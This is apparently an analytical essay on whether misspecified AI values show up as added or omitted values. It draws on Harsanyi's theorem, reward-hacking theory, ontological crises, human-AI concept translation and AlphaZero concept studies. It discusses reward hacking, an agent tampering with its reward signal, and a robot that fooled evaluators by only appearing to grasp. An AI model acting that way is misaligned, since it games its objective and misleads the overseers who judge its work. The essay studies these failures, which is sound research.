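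Suppose the amount of faked wellbeing goes up by one unit and nothing else changes. Humans are indifferent and the AI is pleased, so the AI has an added value. Now suppose one unit of real wellbeing is replaced by one unit of faked wellbeing. Humans are worse off, but the AI is indifferent because the total stays the same, so it also has an omitted value. This test doesn't depend on the choice of list, but it gives the verdict "both" for an AI that seemed to have a single extra liking.

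It returns "both" for every such pair of agents. Let h be the list of human weights and a the list of the AI's weights. A change in the world is a list d that gives the increase or decrease in each feature. Its worth to humans is h·d, which stands for h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ, and its worth to the AI is a·d. Consider the change

d = a − kh, where k = (a·h)/(h·h).

The change a − kh, where k = (a·h)/(h·h), is worth a·h − k(h·h) = 0 to humans, so they are indifferent to it. Its worth to the AI is a·a − (a·h)²/(h·h). If a and h are not proportional, this is greater than zero by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the AI has an added value. Swapping a and h gives a change that matters to humans but not to the AI, so the AI also has an omitted value.

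In the example, h is (1, 0) and a is (1, 1), so k = 1. The formula gives d = (0, 1), which adds one unit of faked wellbeing. With h and a swapped, it gives (½, −½), which turns half a unit of faked wellbeing into real wellbeing. These are the same two kinds of change as before, except that the second now goes in the direction humans like.

With three features, the changes that leave humans indifferent form a plane through the point that represents no change, and so do the changes that leave the AI indifferent. Unless the two planes coincide, each contains points that are not on the other. The AI could have an added value without an omitted one only if one plane lay inside the other without filling it, which is impossible for two planes.

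The argument rests on five premises:

1. Each agent adds up its concerns into one total, so that a large enough gain in one concern makes up for a loss in another.
2. The weights in the total are the same everywhere, however much of a feature there already is.
3. The two agents' weights are not proportional.
4. The world can change in any combination of the features, at least by a small amount.
5. An agent lacks a value if it is indifferent to a change that matters to the other agent.

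If the premise about proportional weights fails, the test can give an odd result. Suppose an AI values −W, the exact reverse of human value. It is indifferent to exactly the changes that humans are indifferent to, so by the test it has no extra or missing values. Yet no AI would be worse for humans to have in charge. The test does not detect the reversed sign because it depends only on whether an agent cares about a change, not on whether the agent favors or opposes it.

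A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows that reversal is the only surprise of this kind. It concerns a society and its members, who all rank gambles by expected utility, that is, by the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. As Danan et al., in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, state it, society is indifferent whenever all its members are if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant, with weights of either sign. Now put the AI in the place of society and let humans count as its only member. The AI has no added value exactly when

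U_A = θU_H + γ,

where θ and γ are fixed numbers. If θ is positive, the AI ranks everything as humans do. If θ is zero, the AI cares about nothing, and if θ is negative, its values are reversed. To exclude reversal, according to Danan et al., one has to require more than shared indifference. Society must also never rank an option lower when every member finds it at least as good.

The first exception is limited because Harsanyi's theorem applies to utilities of any shape, not only sums of features, provided that the agents rank gambles by their expected utility.

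### When enough is enough

Suppose the AI values grain without limit, while humans value it only up to the ten tonnes they can eat. Then U_H = min(U_A, 10), the smaller of the AI's utility and 10. When the store grows from 12 tonnes to 15, humans are indifferent but the AI's utility rises by 3, so the AI has an added value. Because human utility depends only on the AI's utility, any two outcomes that are equal for the AI are also equal for humans, so the AI has no omitted value.

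If the AI stops at ten tonnes and humans want more, the verdict is reversed, and the AI has only an omitted value. If outcomes are certain, the AI has no omitted value exactly when human utility can be worked out from the AI's utility, and no added value exactly when the AI's utility can be worked out from human utility. With fixed weights, this is possible only if each utility is a multiple of the other, plus a constant, so the two errors occur together. The ten-tonne case is an exception because humans give weight to the tenth tonne but not the eleventh, so the weights are not fixed.

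Diminishing returns are not enough to give an AI an extra value without a missing one. If human utility is the logarithm of the AI's, it grows more and more slowly but never stops, so both agents rank all certain outcomes alike and neither error appears. Human value has to level off or fall. A flat part in the utility function is not enough either. For humans, the value of shoes depends on the number of pairs, which is the smaller of the number of left shoes and the number of right ones. An AI that simply counts shoes has an extra value because it cares about a spare right shoe that humans don't value. It also has a missing value because it is indifferent to swapping a left shoe for a right one, which humans care about.

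*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a reason to think the plateau is essential. It studies how the value of an agent's policy depends on the probabilities with which the agent takes each action. The value is always a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities, so it can curve, but it cannot be flat in one region and slope in another. The paper proves that if the agent can vary all its probabilities, any two such value functions that are not constant must either rank all policies the same way or rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This result does not apply to a function such as min(U_A, 10), which is not a ratio of polynomials.

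The exception disappears when we include gambles. If both agents are offered a choice between a certain store of 10 tonnes and a coin toss between 8 and 12, the AI is indifferent, since the toss averages 10. Humans prefer the certain store, because the last two tonnes of the larger store are useless to them and the toss is therefore worth only (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Replacing the certain store with the toss matters to humans but not to the AI, so the AI does have an omitted value, which we might call a concern to avoid shortage.

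*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. An agent moves along a line on which the true reward follows a bell curve and the proxy reward follows a step. The two rewards differ on whether staying at a middle point is better than moving left or right at the toss of a coin, even though the step looks like a coarser version of the curve. A one-sided verdict from levelling off is therefore fragile for an AI that has to act under uncertainty, as nearly every AI does.

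An experiment with two small language models bears on whether real systems want more of things that humans want only in moderation. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, through simple tasks of 100 steps each. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100 by adding to them, while random shocks pushed them up and down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. Whenever a quantity was more than 10 away from its target, the model lost 10 points per step for every unit of distance from the target. The models often did well for dozens of steps and then lost control of one of the quantities. In the most extreme run described, GPT-4o mini kept raising the amount it added, to more than 300 per step, and finished almost 11,000 above the target.

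That looks like an added value, a desire for unlimited amounts of something the task limits, but such a desire should also have shown up when the models had only one quantity to manage. The points worked the same way there, and both models mostly succeeded. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several other explanations. For instance, a model may be copying its own recent actions, in which case its behaviour doesn't reflect a value.

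Another of their suggestions bears on the premise that weights are fixed. Training may teach models to add up their goals in fixed proportions, which is right only for perfect substitutes, goods that can always replace each other at the same rate. An agent with fixed weights puts everything into whichever goal has the larger weight. In a second task, the models had to divide 10 units per step between two stocks, and each stock yielded less the larger it was. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first stock from step 11 onwards and ended with stocks of 1,076 and 154. By the task's formula, it earned about 254 points from its harvests, while an even split would have earned about 337. It also lost points for imbalance, and this penalty had reached 460 points per step by the end.

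An agent with fixed weights would have done much the same, so this run at least fits the premise, even though the task was built to reward balance. Two small models are weak evidence about current models, which handle long tasks far better. The result does show that a model can be told to limit a goal and still pursue it without limit.

### Concerns without an exchange rate

The omitted value that the test finds in the W and F example is suspicious. The AI cares about both real and faked wellbeing, and it is indifferent when a unit of real wellbeing is replaced by a unit of faked wellbeing only because the gain and the loss happen to balance. Similarly, a shopper who is indifferent between £2 and a jar of honey still wants honey, but the test treats this indifference the same way as that of someone who has no interest in honey.

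If the AI doesn't add up its concerns, it can lack a preference between two outcomes without being indifferent between them. Suppose it cares about W and F but has no rate at which it would exchange one for the other. It counts an outcome as better only if one of the two goes up and the other doesn't go down, and it is indifferent only if both stay the same. Replacing a real unit with a faked one raises one and lowers the other, so the AI has no preference, but it isn't indifferent either. A slight improvement to one option would settle the choice for an indifferent agent, but not for an agent that can't compare the options.

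The test finds that this AI has an added value but no omitted value. It has an added value because it likes extra faked wellbeing, to which humans are indifferent. It has no omitted value because any change to which it is indifferent leaves W the same, so humans are indifferent too. If humans cared separately about W and about variety, an AI that cared only about W would have only an omitted value. Both cases violate the premise that each agent adds up its concerns into one total.

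This verdict also stays the same when the list changes, unlike the table at the start of the example. If we describe the AI's separate concerns as T and F, it is indifferent to changes that leave both the same, and these are exactly the changes that leave W and F the same. Harsanyi's theorem covers the case if the AI's separate concerns take the place of society's members and human value takes the place of society. Among agents that rank gambles by expected utility, the AI then has no omitted value exactly when human value is a weighted sum of the AI's concerns. Human value is such a sum on both lists, as 1 × W + 0 × F or as 1 × T − 1 × F. The verdict depends on how many independent concerns the AI has and whether human value can be built from them, not on what they are called.

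Strict priority is another way to keep concerns separate. Suppose the AI always prefers more W and considers F only to break ties. It is indifferent only when both stay the same, so it has an added value and no omitted one. It never gives up real wellbeing for faked wellbeing. An AI with the opposite priority gets the same verdict from the test, but it would give up all real wellbeing for slightly more of the faked kind. A one-sided verdict therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

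This exception runs into difficulty because an agent has to act. When its concerns conflict, its choice in effect trades one for the other, whether or not it has a rate in mind. If it trades them at a steady rate, its choices will match those of an agent with a single total, and the test will again find both errors. The choices of the maze agents that Brown and Young trained nearly fit such a total, the sum of a weight for colour and a weight for shape. Behaviour alone cannot rule out separate concerns inside the network that a later step combines, and finding them would require examining the network itself.

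### When only some outcomes are possible

Return to the AI that values T = W + F, and suppose that only three outcomes can occur:

- Nothing happens, so W and F are both 0.
- People become better off, so W is 1 and F is 0.
- People become better off and also exaggerate, so W and F are both 1.

Humans rate these three outcomes at 0, 1 and 1, and the AI rates them at 0, 1 and 2. The AI has an added value because it prefers the third outcome to the second and humans don't. It has no omitted value because it is never indifferent between two of the outcomes. If a fourth outcome becomes possible, in which W is 2 and F is 0, the AI rates it at 2, the same as the third, while humans rate the fourth at 2 and the third at 1. The AI now has an omitted value as well. Its values haven't changed, but it has gained an option, as an AI does whenever it becomes more capable.

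Considering fewer outcomes can also hide both errors. If people always exaggerate by half, F is always W/2 and T is always 1.5 × W, so the two agents rank every outcome alike. Training can create this situation, as it did for the CoinRun agent, which trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end.

Skalse and colleagues worked out when restricting the options helps. They call one reward a simplification of another if it keeps every tie and reverses no preference, but turns at least one preference into a tie. A proxy that simplifies human value is a case of pure omission. In the opposite case, a refinement, the proxy breaks ties in human value, and the AI has only an added value. They also define a weaker property, unhackability, which two rewards have if they never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders.

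Their main theorem is the published result closest to the proof above. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it leads the agent to take each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. If the agent can adjust the probability of every action slightly in any direction, then two rewards that each rank some policies above others can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order. Pure omissions and pure additions are therefore impossible, except when the proxy ranks all policies equally. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly the best available, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, since both groups leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

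With a finite number of policies, one-sided errors are possible again. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to their owner, while the robot's reward is 1 for each room. No two sets of rooms are worth the same to the owner, so the robot cannot have an added value. It does have an omitted value, because it is indifferent between the attic and the kitchen and the owner is not. But it never prefers the option that is worth less to the owner, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot still has only an omitted value by the indifference test. However, it prefers cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone, worth 3.

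Leaving a room out of the reward is the more obvious kind of omission, but it is not a pure one. Suppose cleaning any of the three rooms is worth 1 to the owner, while the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The owner and the robot never have opposite preferences. But the owner is indifferent between a clean attic and a clean kitchen, and the robot prefers the attic. By the indifference test, that preference means the robot also has an added value.

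Skalse and colleagues also proved that, for any reward and any finite set of policies that do not all lead to the same pattern of behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to that reward nor indifferent between all the policies. They change the reward gradually until two policies tie, which must happen before the two can swap places in the ranking. With a finite set of policies, they can stop at that tie before any pair has swapped, but when the policies fill a whole region, some pair has always swapped already.

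*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the proof also requires that the policies' patterns of behaviour do not all lie on a single line. Along a line, a reward with fixed weights can only rise, fall or stay level, so any two rewards that are not level rank the policies either in the same order or in opposite orders.

Pure omissions can be scarce even in a finite set. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two situations and two actions. An agent that always acts the same way in the same situation has four possible policies in this world. Rewards can produce 12 of the 24 ways to rank these policies without ties. For each of the 12, a simplified reward can make only one pair of policies equal without making all four equal.

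The exception also disappears if an agent can complete part of a task. The cleaning robot's owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2. If the robot can clean half the kitchen, that is worth as much to the owner as cleaning the whole attic. But the robot gets 0.5 for half the kitchen and 1 for the attic, so it prefers the attic and has an added value as well as the omitted one. Tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the kitchen is worth the same, on average, as cleaning half of it, so a robot that can only clean whole rooms also makes both errors if it can randomize.

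## What happens when the AI's concepts do not translate into ours

In the example of real and faked wellbeing, humans and the AI could describe every outcome in the same terms and disagreed only about how much each term should count. An AI that forms its own concepts may lack a term for something humans care about and have terms for things no human has noticed. Comparing the two sets of weights then requires first working out how the two sets of concepts are related.

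### An agent that replaces its model of the world

A single agent's earlier concepts may also fail to translate into its later ones. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space, such as a room, at a certain temperature. The temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom, leaving it with no way to rate the states of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent could avoid it by valuing only its own sensor readings or a reward signal, which stay the same through the change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about the room, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might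 tamper with.

De Blanc's own proposal uses a table that gives, for each state in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. If u is the row of old utilities and φ is the matrix of probabilities, with one column for each new state, then the new utilities are the row uφ.

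In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looked for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that would make the models as interchangeable as possible. Translating a position into the other model, predicting a step there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the first model throughout. The models should also agree about what the agent will see. The best of ten runs produced this map:

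| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the new middle place is an even mixture of the two old inner places. If the agent's goal was to stand at the right end, its old utilities u are (0, 0, 0, 1) and its new utilities uφ are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so it still wants to stand at the right end. If it valued each step to the right equally, u is (0, 1, 2, 3) and uφ is 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

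The translation works less well in the other direction. Suppose the agent believed the corridor had five places, valued only the middle one, and then discovered that there are four. In the second map that de Blanc's program found, the two new inner places correspond to the old middle with probabilities of 0.270 and 0.283, so the new utilities are about 0, 0.27, 0.28 and 0. The agent now only weakly values the two inner places, because a corridor of four has no middle place. It also very slightly prefers one of them, but this is an accident of the search, since the corridor is symmetrical.

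De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first step. It works only for models with a finite list of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also relies entirely on predictions. If two old states give the same sensor readings and respond in the same way to every action, the search has no basis for matching a new state to one rather than the other, even if the agent values one highly and the other not at all. Real and faked wellbeing would be such a pair for an agent that could see only survey results.

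### Translating between two ontologies

When the two sets of concepts belong to a human and an AI, the human's ontology corresponds to the old model and the AI's to the new one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a precise account of this case for people who train an AI by judging behaviour they don't fully understand. In an early experiment that the paper cites, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp.

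Lang and Forré define an ontology as a rule λ that takes any course of events x and returns a list of numbers measuring how strongly each feature is present. A second list, R, gives the weight a person places on each feature. The value of x to that person is the weighted sum, G(x) = R·λ(x). In one of their examples, a child named Alice judges stories by four features. Her weights are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. A story with 3 units of non-linear storytelling and 2 of moral lessons has a value of 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 to her.

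Now suppose that an AI has its own ontology μ, with different features and perhaps a different number of them. A linear translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the AI's list into the human one for every possible course of events, so that λ(x) = Ψμ(x). If there is such a matrix, then

G(x) = R·λ(x) = R·Ψμ(x) = (ΨᵀR)·μ(x),

where Ψᵀ is Ψ with its rows and columns exchanged. The list ΨᵀR contains the human values, rewritten as weights on the AI's features. The AI doesn't need a separate feature for scariness. It is enough that some weighted sum of its features always equals the scariness of the story.

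Lang and Forré expect capable models to allow such a translation, because researchers have repeatedly found human concepts in language models as weighted sums of the networks' internal activations. A less capable model may lack some of the features needed. For example, people care whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true, but a model that can't settle the question has no feature that corresponds to the answer. A model can therefore gain a missing feature as it becomes more capable. Lang and Forré's theory assumes that the translation is exact and that human value is a weighted sum, and they leave approximate and non-linear versions to future work.

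Even with a perfect translation, the weights may not be unique. This happens when the AI's features overlap, so that some of them can be calculated from the others. Suppose the AI keeps track of real wellbeing W, faked wellbeing F and their total T. Humans still value W and the AI still values T. Since T = W + F, each agent's values can go into the same three columns in several ways:

| Human weights on W, F and T | AI's weights on W, F and T | Error |
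|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 and 0 | 1, 1 and 0 | added value |
| 0, −1 and 1 | 0, 0 and 1 | omitted value |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 0, 0 and 1 | one of each |

Here the verdict changes although the list of features stays the same, which can happen only when features overlap. We could adopt a rule for choosing among the possible sets of weights, but different rules give different verdicts. If we choose the description with the fewest non-zero weights, the AI has one added and one omitted value, as in the last row. If we choose the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, the human weights are ⅔, −⅓ and ⅓, and the AI's are ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔. None of these weights is zero, so the AI has only misweighted values, one of them with the wrong sign. The definitions of added and omitted values therefore need a list of features that is agreed on and has no overlaps.

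### How many values a person has

The number of human values also depends on the ontology. Lang and Forré point out that we can always describe a person with a single feature, which they call "goodness". The goodness of a story for Alice is its total value to her, and she gives it a weight of 1. This description fits her ratings exactly as well as the one with four features.

Suppose an AI is indifferent to scariness but otherwise shares Alice's taste in stories. On the list of four, it lacks one of her values. The list of one can't describe the AI, because its utility isn't a multiple of Alice's goodness. If we add a second feature for whatever the AI considers good, Alice's weights are 1 and 0 and the AI's are 0 and 1. The AI now lacks Alice's only value and cares about something to which she gives no weight. The same would be true of any AI whose values are not proportional to hers, including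 one that agreed with her about nearly every story. When Yudkowsky describes a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, he assumes a list long enough for boredom to be a small part of it.

Lang and Forré reject the single feature because it is useless for teaching an AI, since you would already have to know Alice's values to know how much goodness a story contains. They look for features that are easier to know than the values themselves and that make the values easy to work out from a person's feedback. With the four features, Alice's ratings of four suitable stories are enough to calculate all her weights. That is a good reason to prefer four features to one, but a finer list of eight might work as well if Alice rated a few more stories.

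### Three AIs that record wellbeing differently

The example of wellbeing and its imitation shows what can happen when the AI's records differ from the human features. Humans again value only W. The table describes three AIs.

| What the AI records | Human value in the AI's terms | Can new weights give the AI human values? |
|---|---|---|
| T and F | T − F | yes |
| T only | none | no |
| X, Y and F, where X + Y = W | X + Y | yes |

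The AI that records T and F can compute both human features, since W = T − F and F is already on its list. The translation Ψ therefore has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The human weights on W and F are 1 and 0, and ΨᵀR turns them into weights of 1 and −1 on T and F. If this AI values T alone, its weights are wrong, and whether we call the error an added or an omitted value depends on which list of features we use.

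The AI that records only T records 6 both when W is 6 and F is 0 and when W is 2 and F is 4. Humans value these outcomes at 6 and 2, but any formula, linear or not, gives only one answer for a record of 6, so it can't be right for both. If the two outcomes are equally likely, De Blanc's method would value a record of 6 at their average, 4. The AI would then estimate human value correctly on average, but it would still be indifferent between the outcomes. The average is also accurate only if the probabilities are. If faking is the easiest way to raise T, an AI that raises T will make faking more common, and a record of 6 will be worth less than 4 on average.

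The third AI divides real wellbeing into two parts, X and Y, by a distinction that humans don't draw. We can translate its concepts into ours, since W is X + Y, but not ours into its, since nobody can calculate X from W. The extra distinction is harmless if the AI gives X and Y equal weight and F none, because it then has exactly the human values. If it gives X a weight of 2 and Y a weight of 1, it has an added value, because it prefers to exchange one unit of Y for one of X, a change that leaves humans indifferent. No human list contains this value until somebody adds a feature for the distinction. The added value can also do harm, since the AI would accept a loss of 1.9 units of Y for a gain of one unit of X, which lowers real wellbeing by 0.9.

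People may find it hard to notice such a value when they teach the AI. Lang and Forré give an example with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares, where the true goal is to press the button. One ontology has a separate feature for each pairing of the 16 arrangements with the 5 actions, which makes 80 features. The human evaluator ignores rotations and reflections, which leaves 11. The evaluator also sees the grid only from below, so they can't tell some arrangements from their upside-down mirror images.

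Suppose a program learns the goal from this person's ratings and already knows that only pressing can earn a reward. If it can reward mirror images differently, it could add 1 for pressing with the hand beside the button in one arrangement and subtract 1 for doing so in the mirror image. The evaluator considers the two arrangements equally likely, so these rewards cancel in every rating. The learned goal then contains a preference about orientation that more of this feedback can't remove. A program that must treat mirror images alike can't acquire this preference, and Lang and Forré show that the ratings are then enough to identify the true goal.

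### A weight of zero and an absent concept

An AI may ignore real wellbeing (W) because it gives W a weight of zero or because it has no concept of W. In both cases, W contributes nothing to its utility. An AI that gives W zero weight could still report how much W an outcome contains, and giving W a positive weight would be enough to make it care. An AI without the concept could not report this, and changing its weights would not be enough to make it care about W.

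A human concern is absent from an AI's ontology if two possible outcomes have the same description in the AI's terms but humans value them differently. For the AI that records only T, the outcomes (6, 0) and (2, 4) have the same description, but people prefer the first. Renaming or recombining the AI's features leaves the two descriptions identical, and recombining the human features doesn't change which outcome people prefer. Whether the concern is absent therefore doesn't depend on how we list either set of features, whereas a weight of zero can become positive when the list changes.

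This is also a stronger sense of omission than the indifference test provides. Under that test, an AI that records both W and F and values their sum has an omitted value only because its two weights balance exactly, and any change to just one of them would end its indifference. An AI with no record that distinguishes the two outcomes stays indifferent whatever its weights are, so it makes sense to say that it lacks something rather than that its concerns happen to cancel.

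An AI that lacks a concept may still have an added value. For example, the AI that records only T welcomes extra faked wellbeing. An omission that doesn't depend on labels is therefore not a pure omission.

Whether the AI lacks a concept depends on which outcomes are possible. If people always exaggerate by half, the AI can calculate W as two thirds of T. If they begin to exaggerate by varying amounts, it can no longer do this, and the concept becomes absent although nothing inside the AI has changed.

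Whether a human concern is absent also depends on what we count as the AI's description of an outcome. Suppose the AI keeps the original survey forms, and frightened people take longer to fill them in. The forms then contain information about faking, even if the AI has only ever used the totals. If we count everything the AI could calculate from its data, a concern is absent only when the data are the same for both outcomes. That standard doesn't depend on labels, but a capable AI with plenty of data will seldom lack a concern by it. If we count only the features the AI already uses, absent concepts are much more common, but somebody has to decide which calculations are allowed. An AI that stores the square of W has no linear translation to W, although taking a square root would recover it. So whether an AI lacks a concept it could build but hasn't again depends partly on a choice made by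 whoever describes the AI.

An AI can also have a concept but give it the wrong weight because its teachers could not apply the concept reliably. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates computer code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but misses the only flaw in the sample. The ratings are then consistent with any weight on security flaws, even a positive one, so a program that learned from them might come to favour flawed code. Adding a piece of code with a flaw that the person does notice solves the problem, provided that the person's beliefs about each piece of code are known. The program can then work out all the weights, even though the person still misses the first flaw.

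### Concepts that only one side has

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume without proof that concepts divide into those only humans have, those only machines have and those both share. They also doubt that the shared concepts are the same in humans and machines. For example, a part of a network that responds to positive and negative reviews may seem to track sentiment, but they expect a closer look to show systematic differences from what people mean by the word.

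One objection is that larger models trained on more data will come to share our concepts, so absent concepts would be a temporary problem. Hewitt and colleagues reply that some oddities are likely to persist, such as a model's answer changing drastically when one meaningless word in the prompt changes. They also expect systems that surpass humans to develop more concepts that humans lack. This second reply doesn't address absent concepts, because a model could gain many new concepts without losing any human ones, like the AI that divides W into X and Y.

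Another objection is that we can describe any new concept with a long enough combination of existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but argue that long descriptions are impractical. For example, someone without the word "house" would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. If it is possible, many of the concepts that only machines have could be translated, though the descriptions would be very long. Whether a translation exists matters more than its length for counting added and omitted values.

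Their proposed solution is to invent new words, and some of their experiments suggest that a model can use a concept even when it is missing from the model's ordinary use of language. When they asked Gemma, an open language model from Google, to write at least several hundred words, all its answers to the instructions they tested were too short. They then added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. With the new word in the request, many more answers were long enough. The network could evidently already write answers of the required length, but ordinary wording didn't get it to do so.

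They also made a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them, and the training contrasted the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones. When asked for something "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely bad in this sense, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. The word works rather like Lang and Forré's single feature of goodness, but for the machine. People can use it to refer to what the model rates highly, but they can't learn from it what the rating consists of.

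### What AlphaZero sees in chess

Chess offers some of the best evidence about concepts that only a machine has, because centuries of play have left a good record of what humans know. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from the activity of its network. Shared concepts can therefore arise without training to imitate people.

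Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero and humans do not share. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activation space. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step.

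They first checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games don't. They fed 17,184 positions from each source into the network and counted the independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. In the layer that helps choose moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. Variety in the positions themselves doesn't explain the difference, because the positions from human games were very slightly more varied.

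Two filters then removed most of the candidate concepts. The first kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and apply to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

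Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
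| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is small and the puzzles vary in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped test this. The researchers did make this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

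It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned new concepts or only new weights for old ones. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the enemy king's position, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The weakness later allows AlphaZero to give up its queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. Human players already understand provoked weaknesses and sacrifices. They were surprised by the combination and by how much AlphaZero would give up for a long-term advantage. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes AlphaZero as giving less weight than humans to material (the total value of a player's pieces) and more to space and the activity of the pieces. That would be a misweighting of shared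 features. According to the published version, it isn't obvious what unites the examples of a single concept.

AlphaZero and the grandmasters also share the final goal of winning, but they have different concepts of how to win. A concept of this kind that humans lack would become an added value only if an agent came to pursue it for its own sake, as the maze agent did with keys.

The study can't show which human concepts AlphaZero lacks, because it uses AlphaZero's own network to analyze human games. If players recognize a pattern that the network doesn't respond to, that pattern won't appear in the activations. To look for missing concepts, researchers have to start with a list of human concepts and check whether each can be found in the network.

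In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts in another network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. The concepts present in the early layers may be partly lost before the network outputs a move, or they may still be there in a form that the researchers' methods don't detect. Most of the human concepts are therefore present if we take the early layers as the network's ontology, but some may be absent if we take the deeper layers.

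## Whether some concepts are better than others for counting errors

If one list of features were the right one, every error in an AI's values would definitely be either an extra value or a missing one. Philosophers of science have argued since 1974, when David Miller published his weather example, about whether theories also have a right vocabulary.

### Miller's weather

A false theory can still be close to the truth. There are eight planets in the solar system, so someone who thinks there are nine is much closer to the truth than someone who thinks there are nine billion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains, Karl Popper tried to make this idea exact, to show how science could progress even if its theories keep turning out to be false. Pavel Tichý suggested listing some basic conditions and counting how many of them a theory gets wrong.

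Suppose we describe the weather by whether it is hot, whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, and today it is all three. Miller adds two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either both hot and windy or neither. The words "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can express everything that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" can, because anyone who knows which of the first three apply can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy.

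| Theory | In the old words | Errors | In the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| A | not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| B | not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| C | not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Theory A is the best of the three false theories in the old words and the worst in the new ones.

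Logic alone doesn't favour either vocabulary, because the definitions that translate between them have exactly the same form. To us, "Minnesotan" is a compound of simpler ideas, meaning both hot and rainy or neither. Someone who grew up with the new words would see "rainy" as the compound, since they would have to define it as both hot and Minnesotan or neither.

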